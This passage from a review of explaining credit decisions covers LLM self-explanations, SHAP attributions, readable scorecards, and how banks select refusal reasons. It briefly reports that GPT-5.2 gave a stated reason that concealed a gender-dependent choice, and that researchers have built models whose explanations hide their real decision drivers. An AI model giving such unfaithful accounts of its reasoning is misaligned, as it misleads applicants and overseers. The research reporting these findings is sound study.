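If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, they would remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and every model's explanations helped on average. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides.

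It is harder to tell whether that information comes from self-knowledge, because an outsider who saw the same case and answer might write an equally useful explanation. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different model family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
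|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than an outside model's, so models do seem to have some self-knowledge. But the outside model's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. For a bank, this weakens the main argument for having the deciding model write the reasons.

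Explanations can also mislead. In 6 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of the error, but for less than half of it in the two models the researchers checked.

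People may benefit less from a model's self-explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a study.

Models are much worse at stating what would have changed their decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models by having them classify people's incomes, house prices and heart disease risk, then name a change that would have reversed each answer. The researchers had already run the models on every possible combination of the features, so they knew where the answers changed. Without further instructions, the models usually named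 changes that worked but were far too large. To get a house classified as worth more than $1.5 million, o3 suggested the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. When told to make the smallest change that would work, the models often named changes that were too small. On the income data, the share that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent on average.

Either error could harm an applicant. She might be told that she needed a spotless record when a modest improvement would do, or she might reach the stated target and be refused again. A bank that wants to offer counterfactual explanations should search for the change by running the model, even if it is a language model that can answer the question directly.

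Training may improve self-explanations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with preferences about things like ceiling height in a flat. The training data included examples of the choices but not the preferences. When the model was asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed. After the researchers trained it on correct reports for half of the people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. The improvement also extended to preferences that the researchers had not trained into the model.

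A bank could try the same approach with invented lending rules whose weights it knows. But Plunkett and colleagues measured general weights, not the reasons for a single decision, and a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained, which would be too inaccurate for a legal notice.

### Stated reasons and SHAP on real loans

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on lending data. It compares three small language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on about 396,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub. LightGBM was trained on 80 percent of the loans, while the language models had no training on the task. For each test loan, the language models received a list of 21 features and estimated the probability that the borrower would repay in full.

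The researchers then computed SHAP values for all four models on a sample of 250 loans. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen repaid loan than to a randomly chosen defaulted one. The other columns show how much four of the features moved each model's estimates, on average.

| Model | AUC | Sub-grade | Grade | Annual income | Loan term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
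| LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

LightGBM was the most accurate, and averaging its estimates with Gemma's lowered the AUC to 0.70. The language models used many of the same features as LightGBM but almost ignored the length of the loan. They also relied more on LendingClub's grade (A to G) than on its sub-grade (A1 to G5), but that difference means little because the sub-grade includes the grade.

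The researchers obtained the stated reasons by asking each language model whether a named feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They report how the answers compared with SHAP for two features, debt-to-income ratio and sub-grade. All three models answered that the debt-to-income ratio counts against repayment. This matched the SHAP results for Llama and Qwen, but SHAP showed that high ratios raised Gemma's estimated chance of repayment. For sub-grade, the stated direction matched SHAP in all three models.

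One of the six comparisons therefore shows a clear conflict. AlMarri and colleagues write that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, a stronger claim than these results support. The question also bore little resemblance to a refusal letter, because it named a feature without describing any borrower. The models did write a short explanation with each probability, but the published comparison doesn't cover those explanations.

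Even the conflict over Gemma doesn't prove that its answer was unfaithful. A general statement about debt can be true of most borrowers and false of those with the highest ratios. The SHAP values are also estimates, based on only four random orders of the 21 features and five reference profiles. Some come from impossible combinations of features, such as a loan with grade A and sub-grade G5. These may reveal little about how a model treats real loans.

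Overlapping features can also give an attribution a surprising sign. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate raised the estimated chance of repayment, although lenders generally charge risky borrowers more. This is probably because the sub-grade had already accounted for the risk. A language model could show a similar effect with debt and income.

Agreement with SHAP is even weaker evidence that a model can explain its own decisions. Almost anyone would guess that debt counts against a borrower, so a model can give the right direction without any access to its own workings. A more demanding test would use features whose effects are hard to guess, as Plunkett and colleagues did with random preferences.

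A disagreement is still a good reason to investigate, and changing the input is the simplest way to do it. Suppose Gemma refused an applicant with a debt ratio of 30 percent and gave the ratio as a reason. The bank could change it to 15 percent, keep everything else the same and run the model 20 times on each version. If the average estimate fell, then by that comparison the higher ratio had helped her, and the bank should not send the letter. Checking three reasons this way would take 80 runs, compared with about 440 for the SHAP values of one loan. But to find a reason the letter left out, the bank would also have to vary the other features.

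## The view that only readable models should be explained in words

Checking an opaque model's stated reasons takes many runs for each applicant and can still miss a factor. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, institutions should avoid this problem by using a model people can read and explaining in words how it works.

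Her central argument is about explanations that use a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could discard the original and use the imitation to make its decisions. Otherwise, some of the explanations must be wrong. For example, an imitation that agrees with the original on 90 percent of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10 percent.

An imitation of a model may use different features from the original, even if the two always give the same answers. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

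The argument is convincing about imitations, but some statements about an opaque model can still be true. "We would have approved you if you had been using less than 10 percent of your credit limits" concerns one case, and the bank can check it by running the model once. The bank can't easily tell how much that sentence leaves out, whereas with a readable model it can look at the rest of the calculation.

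### Three kinds of readable model

A points scorecard needs the least translation into words. Software can copy the hypothetical applicant's 20 points for credit use straight into a sentence, as in the filled template.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the bank applies in order until one fits. Suppose the bank used this invented list instead of its scorecard:

1. If credit use is above 80 percent and credit history is under 5 years, refuse.
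2. Otherwise, if there are 3 or more recent enquiries and credit history is under 5 years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The first rule applies to the applicant, who has credit use of 88 percent and a history of 3 years. The bank can tell her: "We refused your application because you are using more than 80 percent of your credit limits and your credit history is shorter than 5 years." This explanation needs no reference group, and it correctly presents the two factors as a combination. It is incomplete as advice, because if she cut her credit use to 50 percent, the bank would still refuse her under the second rule for her three enquiries.

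Software can learn such lists from data. Rudin describes the search as

$$\min_f\;\bigl(\text{share of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{size of } f\bigr)$$

Here *f* is a candidate list and its size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, this method produced three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences. They predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Models with fewer inputs also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 4 percent of forms with four.

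An additive model replaces the scorecard's ranges with a curve for each feature, and may include terms for pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The constant *b* is the same for everyone, and each *g* is a curve or surface that the bank can plot. If the bank added one pair term to its scorecard that subtracts 12 points for anyone with credit use above 80 percent and a history under 5 years, the applicant would score 123. Her letter could then state that the combination lowered her score by 12 points, on top of what she lost for each factor. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular model of this kind, Microsoft's explainable boosting machine, whose contributions add up exactly to each prediction.

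### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a public competition to explain models of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features and a record of whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind within two years. According to Rudin, the instructions told entrants to create a black box and then explain it. Her group built a readable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes it.

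They divided the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Within each group, a small scorecard gives points for each feature and converts the total into a probability of default. A second calculation combines the ten probabilities:

$$r(x)=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\,r_k(x)\Bigr)$$

Here *r_k* is the probability from group *k*, α_k is its weight, and σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers also required the estimated risk to move in a sensible direction as certain features changed, so a longer credit history could never raise it.

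Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) later compared this model with others in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They tested the other models on both the original features and a version with each feature divided into ranges.

| Model | Accuracy, features in ranges | AUC, features in ranges | AUC, original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 | – |
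| Single-layer additive model | 73.6% | 0.805 | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The readable model won the FICO Recognition Award. Its lead over XGBoost is too small to matter, but the lender would have gained nothing from an opaque model on this dataset. The single-layer version, one large scorecard, did almost as well and would be easier to explain.

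The result has a weakness as a demonstration of readability because one of the 23 features, an "external risk estimate", is itself a summary of other risk markers. A letter that gave this estimate as the reason would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would then need an explanation of the estimate.

### The cost in accuracy on newer data

Other credit studies find a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues. In that comparison, models that combine many others gained 3 to 5 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the neural network TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets about default.

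But plain logistic regression is a poor stand-in for readable models in general. In the FICO data, cutting the features into ranges raised its AUC by 3 points, about as much as the smallest of those gains. A fairer comparison would use the best readable model a careful analyst could build. Kruschel and colleagues came closer to this by testing seven kinds of additive model against five opaque ones on 20 datasets, though their benchmark was not specific to credit. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports that the additive models were competitive.

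Lenders can also take a smaller step towards readability. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constrained boosted trees so that selected features could only move the estimated risk in the expected direction. A higher debt ratio, for example, could never reduce it. Across five credit datasets, this lowered AUC by almost nothing to 2.9 percent, and typically by less than 0.2 percent on the large datasets. The constraint prevents some absurd reasons for a decision, but nobody can read the resulting trees as they would a scorecard.

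Supposedly readable models can be unreadable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models often learn surfaces for pairs of features that are too irregular for an analyst to check against common sense. On six datasets, models that restricted each surface to a simple bell shape were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and close in accuracy to the more complex ones.

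In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a transparent equation that predicted loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 features together. They measured performance by PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.10 for a random one on this data. Cutting the equation to about seven features reduced the score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Turning those features into yes-or-no conditions worth a few points each reduced it to 0.329.

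That drop is weak evidence about real scorecards. The researchers split each feature at its median without looking for better cut-offs, whereas lenders normally divide a feature into several ranges. The features also included total interest received and the size of the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies.

On a dataset of credit card defaults, a simplified rule that kept only the direction of each feature's effect predicted as well as the full equation. Yet the two ranked roughly one in eight pairs of borrowers in the opposite order. A bank that made decisions with the full equation but wrote its explanation letters from the simplified rule would again be explaining one model with another, so it should use the simplified rule for its decisions too.

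Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. The second looks more practical for credit, since the difference in accuracy between opaque and readable models varies so much between datasets. It would also require lenders to try building readable models.

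### MYCIN and the limits of a true account

Researchers tested readable models long before modern machine learning. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help find errors. The team realised that an English version would show doctors why the program was asking a question. They attached English phrases to the parts of the rules, and software assembled the phrases into sentences.

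These explanations were faithful, because they displayed the rules that MYCIN was using. But after using them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, William Clancey wrote in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it was "completely surprising" how little they could do for a student. The rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them. One rule, for example, was to combine the drug carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the two are more effective together against certain infections.

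William Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, observed that programmers need to know why a step is reasonable when they write it, but they leave the reason out because the program can run without it. Translating the code into English therefore can't recover the reason.

Swartout's remedy, presented in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have software write the medical program and record its reasons. He applied it to a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. XPLAIN started with medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. It combined them with general principles, such as reducing the dose when a patient's condition adds to the drug's dangers. As it broke the task into steps, it stored the facts and principles behind each one. If a doctor asked why the program requested a calcium level, XPLAIN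 could use this record to explain.

Like MYCIN, a scorecard doesn't justify its rules. It shows that three recent enquiries earned the applicant 25 points, but not why enquiries matter. The bank could store the repayment figures behind each factor and, if the figures supported it, add that past borrowers with several recent enquiries missed payments more often. That would be better than letting a language model guess at a cause, but it would still only explain why the bank scores enquiries. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see such justifications as records of why someone wrote a rule, which help people improve it but don't prove it correct.

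### A lender's incentive to choose

Rudin's argument is about mistakes, but a lender may also have reasons to prefer a misleading explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast a developer looking for faults in a model with a bank that has refused a loan. The developer benefits from an accurate explanation, but the bank benefits from one that the applicant can't contest, because she may use it to challenge the decision.

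When a model is opaque, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference group, and different methods often produce conflicting explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. On a set of diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their Shapley values could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. Researchers have also built models whose added explanations hide what drives their decisions.

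An outside examiner who can run the model could catch some of this. Bordt and colleagues argue that she would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups. Applicants can't do that, so the incentive problem is worst for them.

They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested such models in disputes. There is some reason to doubt this expectation, since the hypothetical bank uses a simple scorecard and can still choose between two lawful notices that name different main reasons. Rudin explains why accurate readable models exist by arguing that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple. But if several are simple, a bank can pick the one whose reasons cause it least trouble.

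Publishing the scorecard would let applicants and regulators check every letter against it. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to release their model even if it worked, since a company may profit from a secret formula. Rudin counts secret models as black boxes, however simple they are. By that standard, an unpublished scorecard is a black box to the applicant, even though the bank can read it.

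### What readable models leave unsolved

Correlated features can make a true explanation confusing. In one of the short rules from Lumadjeng and colleagues, a high income counted towards a prediction of default, probably because the other features already captured much of what income normally indicates. "Your income is too high" would be a faithful reason for refusing a loan, but it would make no sense to the applicant. Constraining the direction of each feature's effect would prevent this, but it wouldn't settle how many points to give each of two features that carry almost the same information, and that choice can decide which of them appears in the refusal letter.

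Length is another obstacle, because an applicant can't take in a scorecard with 42 features even though every line is simple. When Lumadjeng and colleagues showed people versions with at most seven features, 92 to 100 percent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. But the main analysis covered 34 people who worked in finance or researched AI, so it doesn't show how well a typical borrower would do. The finance group most often preferred a rule in words, while the AI researchers preferred points.

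Someone also still has to choose which reasons to give. The factor with the fewest points on a scorecard isn't necessarily the main reason, because points have no natural zero. If the bank added 30 points to every range for credit in use and raised the pass mark by 30, all its decisions would stay the same. But the applicant's lowest-scoring factor would now be recent enquiries, at 25 points, instead of credit in use. The bank needs a reference point to rank her factors, just as it would with an opaque model.

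The FICO entry shows how selection can go wrong. For one high-risk borrower, it listed two conditions from each of the two most important groups of features. The last two conditions were that the average age of the borrower's accounts was "48 or less" and "69 or less" months. The second follows from the first, so the four conditions gave only three separate reasons.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept much of Rudin's criticism but propose a different remedy for complex models. They extend her argument about imitations by claiming that if the second model is incomplete, a third must explain how it relates to the first, and so on without end. That claim goes too far, because a bank can test an incomplete explanation without building another model. They also object, more practically, that detailed explanations of complex models overwhelm people and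 simple ones distort what the models do.

Proponents of this view would have experts verify and certify an opaque model's results instead of explaining them to users. They compare opaque models to paracetamol, which doctors prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. This testing can show that a credit model predicts well across thousands of borrowers. But a certified model can still base a score on a wrong figure, and an applicant whose decision letter gives no reasons would not know to dispute it.

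## Which figures a stated reason should rest on

When a bank denies an applicant credit, US law requires it to name the factors that mattered most. Identifying them is partly a question of fact. Once the bank has defined "mattered most", anyone who can run the model can check whether a factor qualifies. But the definition depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with and how it treats factors that act together, and the bank can't settle those choices by calculation.

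### How Wells Fargo's researchers select reasons

Nair and colleagues give one of the most detailed public accounts of how a bank could do this. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the method. The bank first groups related features into factors and chooses a reference that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

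The scores in this method are log odds. If the model estimates that an applicant will default with probability *p*, her score is

$$f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A higher score therefore means a higher risk, the opposite of points on a scorecard.

The researchers tried the method on simulated credit card applications. Their model refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 25 percent. The reference was an imaginary person at the 75th percentile of every feature, whose risk was 1.6 percent. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4 percent, and the method divided the difference of 3.24 in log-odds between her and the reference as follows.

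| Factor | Contribution to the gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit | 1.93 | 59% |
| Enquiries | 1.17 | 36% |
| Balances | 0.13 | 4% |
| Credit use | 0.02 | 1% |
| Overdue debt | 0.00 | 0% |

Nair and colleagues conclude that the principal reasons were the age of her credit and her enquiries, with age much the more important.

### Choosing the reference

In log odds, the cutoff of 25 percent is −1.10. The applicant scored −0.88 and the reference −4.12, so she missed approval by 0.22, while the table explains a gap of 3.24. About 93 percent of that gap lies below the cutoff, where the bank would have approved her. Her three enquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and their effect in this model was close to linear, so with one fewer she would probably have been approved. The table shows why she was riskier than someone with almost no risk, rather than why she was refused.

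Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. A refusal notice explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than approving her, so the natural comparison is with people it only just approved. The notice should also show her where her application fell short, and an applicant far above the pass mark is a poor guide to that. The CFPB commentary allows lenders to compare her with people they only just approved but does not require it.

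The Wells Fargo method would work with such a reference. Its designers say that lenders commonly choose a reference with values at or near the best possible. The designers also consider the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed, but worry that a reference that differs from person to person would be hard to explain to customers. The average of everyone who narrowly passed avoids that difficulty and seems the better default for a refusal notice.

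A bank that compares a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed must also decide which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov compared simulated refused applicants first with 50 randomly chosen people just inside the cutoff, then with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading factor for 32 percent of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. When the researchers replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula and kept the same comparison group, the leading factor changed for only about 7 percent.

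The choice of comparison group can also change the lower-ranked reasons, as it did for the applicant with a recent delinquency and credit use of 53 percent, whose main reason depended on the comparison. Against the random group, the delinquency contributed 1.87 and the age of the credit record 0.40, and every other factor was in the applicant's favour. A notice with two reasons would have given "length of credit history" as the second, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. That reason would have been faithful to the risk formula, which the researchers had deliberately built so that a long history counts against people who use a lot of their credit. Against the similar group, credit use came first at 1.14, the delinquency came second at 0.61, and the age of the record contributed nothing.

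Comparing an applicant with similar people shows what separates her from those who were approved despite the same problem, but it also makes the shared problem less prominent. All 50 of the similar people had a delinquency, so if the lender had recorded this applicant's by mistake, the comparison would have made the error harder to notice. A bank could run both comparisons and print the leading factor from each, here the delinquency and credit use. It can also check its past refusals to see how often the two comparisons give different results. The choice between them matters mainly if they often do, and the bank then has to decide whether it is more important to help people find errors or to show them how others in their position got approved.

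### Factors that matter together

In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting delinquency or enquiries would. If the credit bureau had reported the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

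Ranking factors by how much the score falls when the bank corrects each one alone can also fail, as the researchers show with a reverse case. Suppose the model adds 4 if the applicant has a short history, high credit use, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting one changes nothing because the other still triggers the penalty.

| Factor | Shapley value in either case | Fall if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both faults | Fall if corrected alone, when one fault is enough |
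|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the bank can't use them to tell which kind of penalty it is dealing with. It can distinguish the cases by correcting factors one at a time, but in the second case this method gives no credit to the largest penalty in the record.

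Shanklin and colleagues accept that dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but hold that a lender must still explain why the largest shares should decide what an applicant learns. They go no further, but a practical answer is to treat the pair as one factor. Its attribution is then 4, which puts it first in both cases, and the bank can state in the sentence whether both faults were needed or one was enough. To find such pairs, the bank can compare each factor's Shapley value with the fall in the score when it corrects that factor alone. The two are equal for any factor that acts independently, so a large difference points to a joint effect. With 40 factors, this takes 40 extra runs of the model for each refusal, far fewer than testing all 780 pairs.

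The commentary doesn't define "principal reason". The term could mean a factor that carries a large share of the blame or one whose correction would have helped, and the choice depends on the purpose of the stated reason. Whether two factors interact, however, depends on the model. The CFPB could settle the question by adding an example with a joint effect, since both of its present methods rely on each factor having its own score.

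### Two tests that rank the same notices in opposite order

Researchers have tried to settle such questions with formal measures of faithfulness. Two of the best known come from work by DeYoung and colleagues on text, where one deletes words and watches the model's output. For a credit decision, let *R* be the set of factors that a notice names and *s* a score that is higher when the case for refusal is stronger. Write *x^R* for an application that keeps the applicant's values for the named factors and takes all others from the reference, and *x^{∖R}* for the opposite mixture. Then

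$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the named faults remain, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named faults are removed, so a high value is good. Both seem reasonable to require of a list of main reasons.

In the example where the penalty of 4 applies only when both faults are present, the applicant's total is 9.5 above the reference. The two measures give these results for three possible notices.

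| Factors named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, enquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, credit use | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history, credit use | 5.5 | 4 |

The first notice scores best on sufficiency and is also the one chosen using Shapley values. The second scores worst on sufficiency, because high credit use does no harm without the short history. It scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting credit use removes the whole joint penalty. If either fault alone is enough to trigger the penalty, the ranking of the first two notices reverses on both measures.

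Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts are possible even in a model where adding a feature never lowers the score. In their example, which has four features and three explanations, a different explanation is best on sufficiency, on comprehensiveness and on infidelity, which tests how well the attributions predict changes in the score.

They also show that the selection method from Wells Fargo has a measure of its own. Suppose a notice *N* names *k* factors. One repeatedly switches a random group of factors, *D*, to the reference values and computes

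$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

The test correlates the fall in the score with the share of the named factors that a group contains. If it gives the most weight, in a specific pattern, to groups with very few or nearly all of the factors, the notice with the highest correlation is always the one that names the factors with the largest Shapley values. A bank that used this version of the test to validate its Shapley-based notices would always pass, and would learn nothing about whether Shapley values were the right basis.

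They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that one must state what an explanation claims before testing it. This is more convincing than treating the measures as rival estimates of one hidden quantity, since the measures in the table conflict even though every number is exact. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant looking for errors, because it measures what would happen if the named entries turned out to be wrong. Sufficiency is more useful to an examiner who wants to know whether the stated faults could account for the refusal on their own.

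### Features that overlap or correct one another

Joint effects come from the model, but correlations in the data can make features' contributions misleading even when the model only adds them together. In the Wells Fargo example, the applicant had made three credit enquiries in the past 12 months and four credit card enquiries in the past 24. The first feature contributed 1.01 and the second 0.19. Nair and colleagues suspect that this difference is partly an accident, because the two features are so highly correlated that the model could have shifted weight from one to the other.

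Grouping the two enquiry features avoids asking which was the real reason, a question with little point. It also avoids combining one of the applicant's enquiry figures with the other from the reference. Such a combination can be unlike the data the model learned from, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. Some lenders group features by adding up their separate attributions, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research centre FinRegLab drew up from discussions with large banks. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the group. For the two enquiry features they were close, with a sum of 1.20 and a group value of 1.17, but a bank should check this on its own model before relying on the sum.

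A harder problem is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to default but helps the model interpret another feature. Suppose holiday shopping raises everyone's card balance by $500 in December, and the month in which people apply is unrelated to whether they repay. Subtracting $500 from December balances will improve the model's predictions, so the model will use the month.

Suppose an applicant who owes $2,000 in June is compared with a reference who owed $2,000 in December. Their balances are the same, so the month gets the whole attribution, and the notice would list "month of application" as a reason. That reason would be faithful to the model, but if the applicant waited until December and shopped like everyone else, her balance would be $2,500 and the model would treat her exactly as before.

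Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that popular attribution methods systematically give weight to features that are statistically unrelated to the outcome, and that counterfactual explanations can include them too. Earlier work supports this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data built to contain such features, known as suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the attributions in a simple two-feature case. These researchers take the view that a feature is important only if it is statistically related to the outcome.

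That definition suits a scientist who wants to learn what predicts default. It doesn't fit a refusal notice as well, because US law entitles the applicant to know the factors the lender scored, even if she can't see how they relate to her creditworthiness. Leaving out the month would hide something that affected her score. Instead, the bank can serve both purposes by replacing the two features in its model with one seasonally adjusted balance, so that notices no longer list the month of application as a reason.

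### Conditional weight of evidence

In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov proposed a figure that describes how much a factor reveals about an applicant once the rest of her record is known. Lenders have long used weight of evidence, which measures how much more common a value is among people who defaulted than among people who repaid. The conditional version is specific to each applicant:

$$W_j(x)=\ln\frac{P(\text{default}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{default}\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})}{1-P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})}$$

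Here *x* is her whole record and *x₋ⱼ* is the record without factor *j*. Suppose 10 percent of people with her history, enquiries and late payments default, but 20 percent of those who also share her credit use do. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so her credit use is ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence against her.

This figure needs no reference applicant, but its designers state that it is not a reason for a refusal. If two features record the same missed payment, for example, removing either one loses no information, so each has a value of zero. A notice based on these values would never mention the missed payment. Conversely, if two features are informative only in combination, each may get the full value of the pair. The method also does not remove suppressors. The month of application helps to predict default once the balance is known, so its value would not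 be zero.

The conditional value is more useful as a check on attributions. For the applicant with the 24-year credit record, the age of the record had a conditional value of 0.04 and an attribution of 0.40 against the random group. A compliance officer who saw both figures would have good reason to recheck the comparison before sending the notice.

The check depends on estimates that a real lender may find hard to make. In the simulation, the best general method got the direction right in at least 96 percent of cases where the true value was above 0.25 in size. But that model was already accurate, and the researchers had data on everyone who applied. A lender usually knows repayment outcomes only for the people it approved. Restricting the simulated data in this way changed the true values for refused applicants by an average of 0.54 for credit use and 0.74 for delinquency, enough to turn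 a weak signal into a strong one.

### Disagreement between methods and tests on credit data

A lender that buys explanation software may never see most of these choices, because the software's designers have already made them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about explanation methods that give different answers for the same prediction, and 84 percent said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers call for principled ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

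*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare a bank some choices between conflicting explanations, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since two methods can make the same mistake. Testing each method against the model's behaviour would be better.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested commercial explanation software in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford University used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. They treated 3,000 credit card applicants with an estimated default risk above 10 percent as refused. Five companies then used their tools to name the four features that contributed most to each refusal.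 The researchers also tested four versions of two free tools, SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near one applicant.

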